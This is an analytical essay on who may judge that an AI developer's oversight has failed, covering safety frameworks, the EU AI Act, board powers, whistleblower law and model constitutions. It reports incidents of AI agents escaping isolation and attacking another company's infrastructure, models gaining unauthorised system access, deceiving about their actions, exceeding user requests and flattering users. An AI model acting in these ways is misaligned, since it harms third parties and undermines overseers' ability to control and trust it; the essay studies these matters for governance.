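# Who May Judge That an AI Developer's Oversight of a System Has Failed, and on What Authority

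## What it means to judge that oversight has failed

Companies that build advanced AI systems also build the safeguards around them. They test a model before release, monitor how people use it, block some requests and withhold certain abilities from the public. In most cases, the same company decides whether those measures are working. Others may disagree, such as an engineer who thinks colleagues skipped a test or a government that thinks a safeguard is too easy to get around. Law and political philosophy matter as much as engineering in settling who may declare the company wrong and who may act on that judgment.

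The same few parties recur in these disputes. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, trains and supplies the model. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, that uses the system in its own work. Regulators are public bodies with legal powers over developers, deployers or both. External evaluators are people or organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety claims. They usually have no power to issue orders.

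Oversight is the set of tests, monitoring, restrictions and human decisions by which a developer keeps an AI system within set limits. Researchers who study the people watching a system in use define it more narrowly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when they see a risk, and judges its success by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. Both monitoring and intervention are necessary. Someone who can watch but not intervene has responsibility without the means to act on it, and Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create only an illusion of control.

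The paper also splits the work of oversight into layers, with examples from hospital radiology. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. A system designer looks across many cases for a slow decline in accuracy and retrains the model. A compliance officer uses patient reports to insist on that retraining. Because these people see different things, one can miss a failure that is obvious to another.

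Oversight has failed when the developer's measures no longer keep the system within its limits, or when the developer no longer applies them. A wrong answer from a model is not in itself an oversight failure, since every developer expects some errors.

### Four kinds of failure

In practice people use the word "failure" for at least four situations, and proof of one may be no proof of another.

The plainest kind of failure is a breach, where someone or something gets past a safeguard. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), recounts a case from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The two sides could therefore agree that a breach was possible and still disagree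 about whether oversight had failed in any way that mattered.

A developer can also break its own published rules. Several large developers have a safety framework that says which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given threshold. A company can ignore its framework without anyone breaching a safeguard or being harmed. People often disagree about what a framework requires. OpenAI's framework, as Perez describes it, commits the company to halt further development of a model at a "Critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls, moved the model into isolated test environments, and continued developing it. Whether OpenAI kept its commitment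 depends partly on whether the duty to halt applies when the company cannot rule out that a model has reached the level, or only when the model has reached it.

Harm can also occur when everyone has followed the rules. Article 82 of the EU's AI Act covers something close to this. A national authority may find that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must then require the company to remove the risk. This case fits the definition of oversight failure awkwardly, because the measures kept the system within its limits but the limits were set in the wrong place. The challenger is disputing how much risk is acceptable, and a developer's technical knowledge gives it a much weaker claim to decide that question.

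Finally, the developer may be unable to direct or stop the system at all. In July 2026, during an internal test with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They broke out to the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. This was also a breach, but in this case the victim ended the intrusion. OpenAI could presumably have shut the agents down, but that ability was of little use while it did not know what they were doing.

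A developer accused of one kind of failure often answers with evidence about another. For example, when people complain that a system causes harm while working as designed, the developer may reply that nobody has got past its safeguards. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint.

### Alleging, finding, ordering and reviewing

To "judge" that oversight has failed can mean any of four separate acts: alleging a failure, finding after looking at the evidence that it occurred, ordering a remedy such as a restriction or a withdrawal, or reviewing that order if the company or anyone else objects. The same party need not do all four.

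Older safety law sharply separates judging that a danger exists from having the power to shut down a workplace. Perez explains that an American employee who reasonably believes a task would cause death or serious injury may refuse to do it, but has no right to shut down the plant. An inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot shut it down either. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal district court for an order, and a higher court can review that court's decision.

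The AI Act divides the acts differently, giving the finding and the order to one body and the allegation and review to others. Individuals may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, and the European Commission expects such complaints to be essential to enforcement. Perez points out that the authority need only take a complaint into account. But once it has "sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate that system. The authority makes the finding and, under Article 82, gives the order. The Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified.

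Much confusion comes from running these acts together. Hospital managers' lack of knowledge about machine learning is a good reason to keep them from ordering a model offline worldwide, but it does not justify ignoring their reports. A right to complain can also be mistaken for a check on a developer when nobody has to act on the complaint. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability that likewise requires more than a right to complain: others must be able to observe the conduct, a competent body must be able to demand a justification for it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Publishing test results meets only the first requirement.

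An override is an order that replaces the developer's judgment about its own system with someone else's. Contestation means challenging a decision by the developer or the overrider before someone who must answer with reasons. Rost treats affected people's practical ability to contest decisions as a requirement separate from accountability. This ability bears on legitimacy, the quality that gives someone with the power to decide the right to do so.

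### Four questions about stopping a system

Perez supplies the most developed framework for taking such a dispute apart. He calls its elements technical affordances, interruption authority, epistemic triggers and epistemic standing. In plainer terms:

1. What can technically be stopped, where, and with what side effects?
2. Who has the authority to stop it?
3. What evidence is enough to justify stepping in? (the trigger)
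4. Whose knowledge counts in starting, supporting or contesting the challenge? (standing)

Deciding to stop an escalator should be easy, because the danger is in plain view and recognising it takes no expertise. Anyone present may press the stop button. Even so, in February 2026, for more than twenty minutes, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, walked past a man caught in an escalator, and none pressed the marked button. He died ten days later. Deciding to stop a chemical plant is harder, because an abrupt halt can cause the release the operators want to prevent. The law therefore assigns shutdown to trained staff who follow a set sequence.

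Perez argues that when an AI system acts on its own, the party with the legal authority to halt it may lack the technical means, and the party best placed to notice the danger may have neither the authority nor the means. The company that profits from the system may also have little reason to interrupt it.

Perez limits his framework by treating a stop as a fail-safe, for use when ordinary safeguards have already failed. His questions suit an order to suspend a model better than an order to retrain it or to publish a missing test. With small changes they can also apply to milder remedies, and the question about standing applies to each of the four acts. A nurse's observations, for example, may be enough to start an inquiry but far too little to settle it.

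### Knowledge and interest

The developer usually knows its system's capabilities first and most fully. It designs the tests, interprets the results and influences what outsiders can examine. It also has legal, financial and reputational reasons to keep the system running. Perez calls this the epistemic conundrum of AI, and no arrangement for judging oversight easily avoids it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a test from earlier research, under which an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Roughly, the overseer must be able to change what happens, know the relevant facts, control their own conduct, and want the right things. The test concerns individual people, but it also applies reasonably well to organisations. A developer has considerable power and access, but its intentions are open to doubt.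 Outsiders' intentions are often easier to trust, but they tend to lack power and access.

A developer's judgment of its own oversight can be sound even if it is open to doubt. The developer stands to lose heavily if its system causes a disaster, so it has a motive to find faults before anyone else does. But withdrawing the system costs the company money immediately, while the harm from leaving it in use may come later and fall on other people. Giving the decision to an outsider does not by itself produce a neutral judge, because outsiders have interests too. A rival gains if the system is suspended, and a hospital facing a lawsuit would rather blame the software than its staff.

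Rost thinks that making the developer share what it knows would help a lot with simple tools. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, predicts no better than untrained volunteers, and a trade secret is the main obstacle to outsiders checking it. Sharing would help less with recent frontier models, because they can detect a test and change their behaviour during it, and access to their internal parameters and training records does not solve that. Rost offers this contrast as a hypothesis, drawn from six cases that he rated alone. Anthropic's own safety policy gives it some support. In a passage that Perez quotes, Anthropic accepts that, at a certain level of capability, AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might also be good at obscuring evidence. If so, the developer still knows more than outsiders do, but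 its advantage is less secure than it appears.

### A hospital and its triage model

Suppose that a hospital in an EU country uses a model to rank arriving emergency patients by urgency. Over two months its nurses record nineteen patients whom the model ranked as non-urgent and who needed intensive care within hours. The hospital tells the developer that oversight has failed. The developer answers that its safeguards work: the model still passes every test, the monitoring shows no change, and nobody has tampered with anything. (The hospital, the model and the numbers are invented.)

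Both may be right. The developer is denying a breach, and the hospital is alleging harm within the rules.

The hospital can switch off its own copy of the service and go back to ranking by nurses if it has kept enough trained staff. The developer can go further by restoring an earlier version or withdrawing the model from every customer. None of these steps helps the nineteen patients, and a general withdrawal could hurt patients at hospitals where the model outperforms the tired people it replaced.

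The authority to act on a failure of oversight is narrower than the capacity to recognise one. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance classes systems that prioritise emergency-department patients as high-risk, so long as they perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis. Article 26 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires a deployer with reason to think that such a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, to suspend its own use and inform both the provider and the relevant authority. It does not give a hospital any power over other hospitals' use of the system. The duty is also not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says that the obligations for high-risk systems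 as a whole were postponed to 2027 or 2028. Until then, the hospital has to rely mainly on its contract, its control over its own wards and whatever other law applies.

The two sides would probably spend most of their time arguing about the evidence. Nineteen cases mean little unless we know how many patients the model ranked and how often nurses make the same mistake. In one real dispute, the parties ended up far apart even with much better data. Researchers at a New York medical school tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health chatbot, on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the chatbot understated the urgency of more than half of the true emergencies. OpenAI had said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Its spokesperson objected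 that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT, as OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reported.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) then challenged the result. The 51.6% figure came from 33 of 64 answers, all about variations of four cases. The study gave the basic version of those four cases to six other leading models. The models advised too little urgency 17% of the time in the original format, which forces a choice between four letters, and 50% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in free text. But every free-text answer counted as a failure advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring scale treated as less urgent than an emergency.

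OpenAI's objection to the test format had some merit, though a more natural format did not improve the results on these cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the original allegation. It does show that a careful study by qualified outsiders can still be an allegation rather than a finding.

How much proof the hospital needs depends on what it wants to happen. Under the AI Act, "reason to consider" that there is a risk is enough for it to suspend its own use. The authority needs "sufficient reason" to open an evaluation, and must make a finding before it can order anything under Article 82. It is sensible for the standard to rise, because a mistake does more harm at each step. However, the duty to suspend concerns use that follows the instructions, and Perez notes that the provider writes them. If they tell staff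 to enter full sentences and the nurses typed abbreviations, the developer can say that the hospital misused the model.

The nurses know what became of their patients, but the developer can learn this only if hospitals pass it on. The developer can compare results across all its customers and so distinguish a flaw in the model from a problem in one emergency department. The hospital cannot make that comparison, and Perez observes that deployers cannot inspect the model either. Someone has to examine both bodies of evidence together. An external evaluator could do it if both parties agreed to open their records. A market surveillance authority would not depend on the developer's goodwill, since the European Commission lists access to providers' documentation, data sets and source code among such authorities' powers.

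## The developer as judge of its own oversight

A developer's own staff judge its records before a regulator examines them. For the most capable models, they usually follow the company's safety framework.

### From test to threshold to response

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a typical process. Staff test whether a new model can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or improve AI systems without much human help. They report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees appointed by the company's leadership, which considers whether the model has reached either of two levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must also be in place during development.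 Staff then report on the safeguards, the group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides.

Each step in this process relies less on measurement than the one before. A test can show fairly directly whether a model finds software flaws, but deciding whether that ability counts as "Critical" takes interpretation. Whether the remaining risk is worth taking is hardly a technical question, and the person who decides it is also responsible for the company's revenue.

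Anthropic assigns the decision in much the same way. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, specialists draft a Risk Report on the company's models and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans. The board normally receives the report after they have approved it.

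The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on early-warning tests, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a "critical capability level". If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low), and a governance body within the company decides whether the case is good enough.

The companies differ more in what they promise to do when safeguards fall short.

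| Framework | If safeguards fall short | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No release at "High"; at "Critical", no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The main decisions come before release |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | A duty to delay in two competitive situations; otherwise Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause | A Risk Report every three to six months covers all publicly deployed models |
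| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | No general release until a company body accepts the safety case | The company revises the safety case after release and may change the safeguards |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, reasoning that a developer that pauses alone may leave development to less careful rivals and make the world less safe.

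The current duty to delay therefore depends on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it must match them. The most likely situation falls between these two, a close race in which some competitors are careless, and in that case Anthropic promises only to seriously consider a pause. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, described below, must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead rests largely on rivals posing similar risks anyway.

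The other two companies' frameworks have similar escape clauses. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind warns that its adherence may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. The argument for such clauses is reasonable, since a lone pause may achieve little. But they make the frameworks harder for a challenger to use, because even after proving that a model's safeguards are inadequate, the challenger must still show that the company's own rules forbid releasing it.

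Developers also write the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles its pace and automated research is a plausible cause. In July 2026 the company clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if it estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Its reason, that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, is fair, but the clarification removed one way a model could meet the threshold. This matters because both duties to delay and the policy's automatic requirement for outside review apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic's board approves such changes after consulting the trust, and the company publishes a record of them.

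Anthropic grades itself on its softer goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one of them on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. A comparison with outsiders' results is better than a bare claim of success, but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

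In August 2026 OpenAI called the rules in its safety framework outdated and said it was rewriting them, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. It did so during the episode in which critics accused it of breaking those rules.

### The same arrangement in European rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives a developer's judgment of its own oversight a semi-official form. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build products on them. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

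Measure 4.1 requires the developer to describe and justify how it will decide whether a serious risk is acceptable. Normally it defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and allows a margin in case its tests miss something. Under Measure 4.2, the developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria. If it does not, or can foresee that it soon will not, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks before going ahead and, where necessary, withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

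The Code mentions withdrawal and recall, so it plainly covers models that customers are already using. Anthropic's policy provides for regular reports on such models but has no procedure for withdrawing one. Under the Code, however, the company still makes the first judgment. A European official who thinks a model is too dangerous has to show that the developer chose unreasonable criteria or applied them badly.

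In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to these rules with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI. It overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework*, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the newer one depends on legal thresholds for computing power. A model could therefore be acceptable under one but not the other.

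### Who can overrule management

Each company has people above or beside the chief executive who are supposed to step in if he judges badly.

A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's business. The *Preparedness Framework* lets the board reverse management's decisions, and a Safety and Security Committee oversees safety on the board's behalf. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. He left that September, when the committee became independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

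The committee's strongest powers come from promises that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, when it needed them not to oppose its corporate restructuring. The committee remains part of the foundation, and its chair may attend the business's board meetings but not serve as a director of the business. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would permit the release. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

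This power goes well beyond checking whether management followed the rules, because the committee may conclude that the rules were too lax. Its main weakness is probably that a handful of outside directors must rely mostly on OpenAI's staff to learn of any reason for a halt. The promise is also clearest about models awaiting release. Ordering a popular product off the market would be a bigger step, though the power to require safety measures could arguably include it.

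OpenAI has had one test of whether a board can overrule its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had full legal authority to remove him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered to hire them. Altman returned before the end of the following week, by which time most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

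A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the board to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, though the episode is often described as a safety board losing to commercial interests. The dismissal is therefore little guide to how a well-documented safety order would fare. It does show that legal authority was not enough when the directors gave hardly any public reasons and the staff they needed to carry on the work refused to accept the decision. A committee that stopped a major release today would also depend on OpenAI's staff.

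Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. The safety policy gives them regular briefings, a veto over the choice of outside reviewers and, since April 2026, the right to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. A report needs their approval only when the argument about rivals plays a major role. The trustees are told the outcome of ordinary decisions and can use their power over board seats if they disagree, but that is a slow way to deal with a dangerous model. Unlike OpenAI's committee, which can block a particular release, they mostly influence who will make the next decision.

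Pressure from investors has grown. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November raised a record $81 billion.

### Verdicts against themselves

Despite these incentives, developers found fault with their own work several times in 2026, and some of those findings were expensive.

OpenAI paused first. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the attack on Hugging Face and doubts about Astra's cybersecurity abilities. The company halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). A second pause, of training and evaluation for its most capable models, lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after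 a research model gained limited access to the internet.

During that second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The Wall Street Journal had broken the story hours earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The timing was bad for business because OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

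The standard OpenAI applied is less clear than the result. The levels in its framework measure dangerous abilities, but these complaints were about conduct. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within authorised limits and one on reporting its own actions. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible way to catch a decline, but it assumes that the predecessor was good enough. OpenAI kept selling the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, although Jackson notes that on the day of the cancellation the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

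Anthropic's findings in August were about four incidents that had already happened. In three, its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. The fourth occurred in tests by the AI Security Institute. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. The incidents therefore changed how much weight Anthropic gave to tendencies it already knew about.

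On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further step: the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that more than 100 technical employees would move to safety and related work. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That condition leaves Anthropic to judge its own progress, although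 outside evaluators now work within the company and may well have a view on it.

These decisions count in the developers' favour, with two qualifications. First, outsiders had supplied part of the evidence. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents, and the AI Security Institute reported one of Anthropic's four incidents. Second, each company held back something it was not yet selling. Delaying a future model costs money, but nobody's business depends on that model yet. Withdrawing a current model breaks contracts and disrupts customers' work, so a developer's willingness to delay a model is weak evidence that it would withdraw one.

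At least one developer has withdrawn something from use. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that something was off. It had released the update anyway because the measured results and the reactions of trial users were good. The update was easy to withdraw because an earlier version was ready to replace it.

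### Whether the system may judge

The model is another possible judge inside the company. It may take part in more of the work than any single employee, and might notice that someone has disabled a safeguard or is training the model in secret. But Anthropic and OpenAI both instruct their models not to enforce any conclusions they reach about oversight.

Anthropic explains its position most fully in its constitution for Claude (January 2026), which describes the character and conduct it wants its models to have. If the parties Claude serves disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official decision-making processes. The company bases this authority on current laws and norms, which make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and not on any special virtue or wisdom. It also argues that an AI that chose another overseer, or none, would already be dangerous.

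The constitution also covers what Claude should do if that authority breaks down. If Claude finds strong evidence that thieves have stolen its weights (the numbers that make up the model), or that someone at Anthropic is training it without permission, it should stop helping and become passive. It should do the same if Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders on its own initiative, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

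OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that faithfulness to human intent is now the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. In a 2025 edition, OpenAI more bluntly told models not to adopt aims of their own, such as evading shutdown or enforcing law and morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example. OpenAI starts from what people want of the model and Anthropic from who is answerable for it, but their rules on acting against human overseers are much the same.

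The shared reason is that people cannot yet check a model's judgment from outside. Suppose two models each announce that their developer's oversight has failed and that they must resist being retrained. One is right, but the other has picked up bad values in training or believed a forged document from a user. Their overseers see the same behaviour from each. A rule that lets a model resist when it is sure would protect both models, and since many copies of a model run at once, they could all make the same mistake. The faults that developers reported in 2026 strengthen this argument, because a model prone to motivated reasoning, or to deception about its own actions, is a poor judge of whether its restrictions are still justified.

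One objection is that the rule also protects a bad developer. If the company itself has abandoned its safeguards, the AI system may be the only other party that knows, and it can do little more than refuse to work. Anthropic accepts this drawback in its constitution, acknowledging that its approach rules out resistance even where resistance would be right. A developer's legal responsibility does not by itself settle who should judge its oversight. A factory owner is responsible for workers' safety, but we usually treat that as a reason to send inspectors rather than to let the owner decide whether the factory is safe.

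I think the objection defeats a broader claim than the one Anthropic makes. The constitution gives the company final authority over its model. That doesn't give it final authority over courts or regulators, and a model that accepts correction leaves those bodies free to intervene. But the argument then depends on those bodies existing. The weaker the outside checks on a developer, the greater the disadvantage of a model that will do no more than withdraw its help.

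Judging and obeying also overlap, because Claude must judge its overseers before it can become passive, by deciding that the evidence is strong or that the misconduct is extreme. Anthropic tolerates this judgment because people can undo a refusal more easily than an act of sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the risk that its models are misaligned, which lets the model give evidence without having any power over the outcome.

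### Speed and knowledge against self-interest

Speed is the developer's best argument for judging itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, faster than any regulator could assess a complaint. Training runs have no live internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

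Those 35 seconds, however, start only when someone gives the order. A faster switch would not have shortened the four days OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The automatic stop is the more important improvement because it works even if nobody has recognised the problem or is willing to admit it.

The developer is also better placed to judge because it knows more about the system, especially before release. Few outsiders could have tested GPT-6.1 Astra, let alone compared it with its predecessor on OpenAI's internal evaluations. But the company's judgement is limited by its evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the day of the cancellation, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Full safety cases like those used in aviation and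 nuclear power remained an aspiration, so OpenAI does not claim it can prove its systems safe to that standard.

Critics and developers agree about self-interest more than one might expect. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel the model but should not have been the one to decide, because the rewards for having the best model are large and trailing companies have even more reason to ignore safety concerns. He adds that OpenAI apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which was calling for restraint while leading the race and preparing to sell shares.

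Amodei replies that competition can also reward caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, after which other companies became more interested in that practice. This effect seems plausible for practices that outsiders can see, but it is a weaker safeguard when a developer decides privately that a test result is good enough, which is the issue here. Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Anthropic's policy describes having third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate as probably the best arrangement. OpenAI likewise supports common international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

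A developer's verdict on its own safeguards deserves more weight when it is unfavorable. A company that says its safeguards have failed, and gives up revenue as a result, is speaking against its interest, so others have fairly good reason to believe it. They should still be a little wary. Jackson expects some people to see the cancellation as publicity, and a company that slows down may hope that new rules will slow its rivals too. When a company finds that its safeguards work, it is saying what it would have wanted to say anyway, so the finding deserves about as much weight as the evidence that others can check. It therefore makes sense to let a developer halt its own model without anyone's permission, at least where customers have an alternative, and to treat its decision to continue as open to challenge.

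## Employees, business customers, users and the public as challengers

People who might dispute a developer's decision to continue with a system see different parts of the problem. An engineer may know that a colleague skipped a test. A hospital knows how the system performs on its own wards, and a patient knows about only one decision. The wider public depends mostly on what others disclose. All of them can complain, but few of those who receive complaints have to do much about them.

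### What employees may report

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect reports of lawbreaking, did not cover many of the risks they feared because those risks were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch 2026) reports that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The signers wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and freedom to go public if that failed.

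California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, meets part of that demand. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the Labor Code section that FindLaw reproduces, such a company may not silence or punish a "covered employee" for a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk; or
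- the company has broken the state's frontier AI law.

The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the list does not include journalists.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, the events that developers must report to the state. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, finds this definition unclear, and a court may have to decide whether it includes everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. The definition leaves out contractors, whom developers often hire to test models. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that had backed an early draft, complained to the San Francisco Public Press (*California's New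 AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*) that legislators had "winnowed" the protection down to certain staff and certain threats.

The danger test is demanding. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to one person.

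LawAI reads California's general whistleblower law as protecting any employee who reports lawbreaking to a government agency, whatever the scale of the harm. This matters because SB 53 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to comply with their own published safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues describe SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold, but this understates its effect, because an employee can now report a company for breaking its promises about safeguards. The protection still depends on what the company has promised, and the frameworks leave developers plenty of discretion.

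Suppose an OpenAI engineer had warned the attorney general in June 2026 that agents might escape a test and attack another company, as they did a month later. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of conduct. But the engineer would also have needed reasonable cause to believe there was a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and that standard would be hard to meet with a concern about a badly sealed test environment. Evidence that OpenAI had skipped a precaution in its framework would have been a safer basis for the report.

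Connecticut's law, from 2026, is narrower, and the EU's rules are broader in most respects.

| | California | Connecticut | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Covered employees; any employee for lawbreaking | Employees responsible for specified AI risks; any employee for lawbreaking | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or lawbreaking | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or lawbreaking | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
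| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, the company | The company; the rule on danger names no outside recipient | The company or a public authority; the press in some cases |
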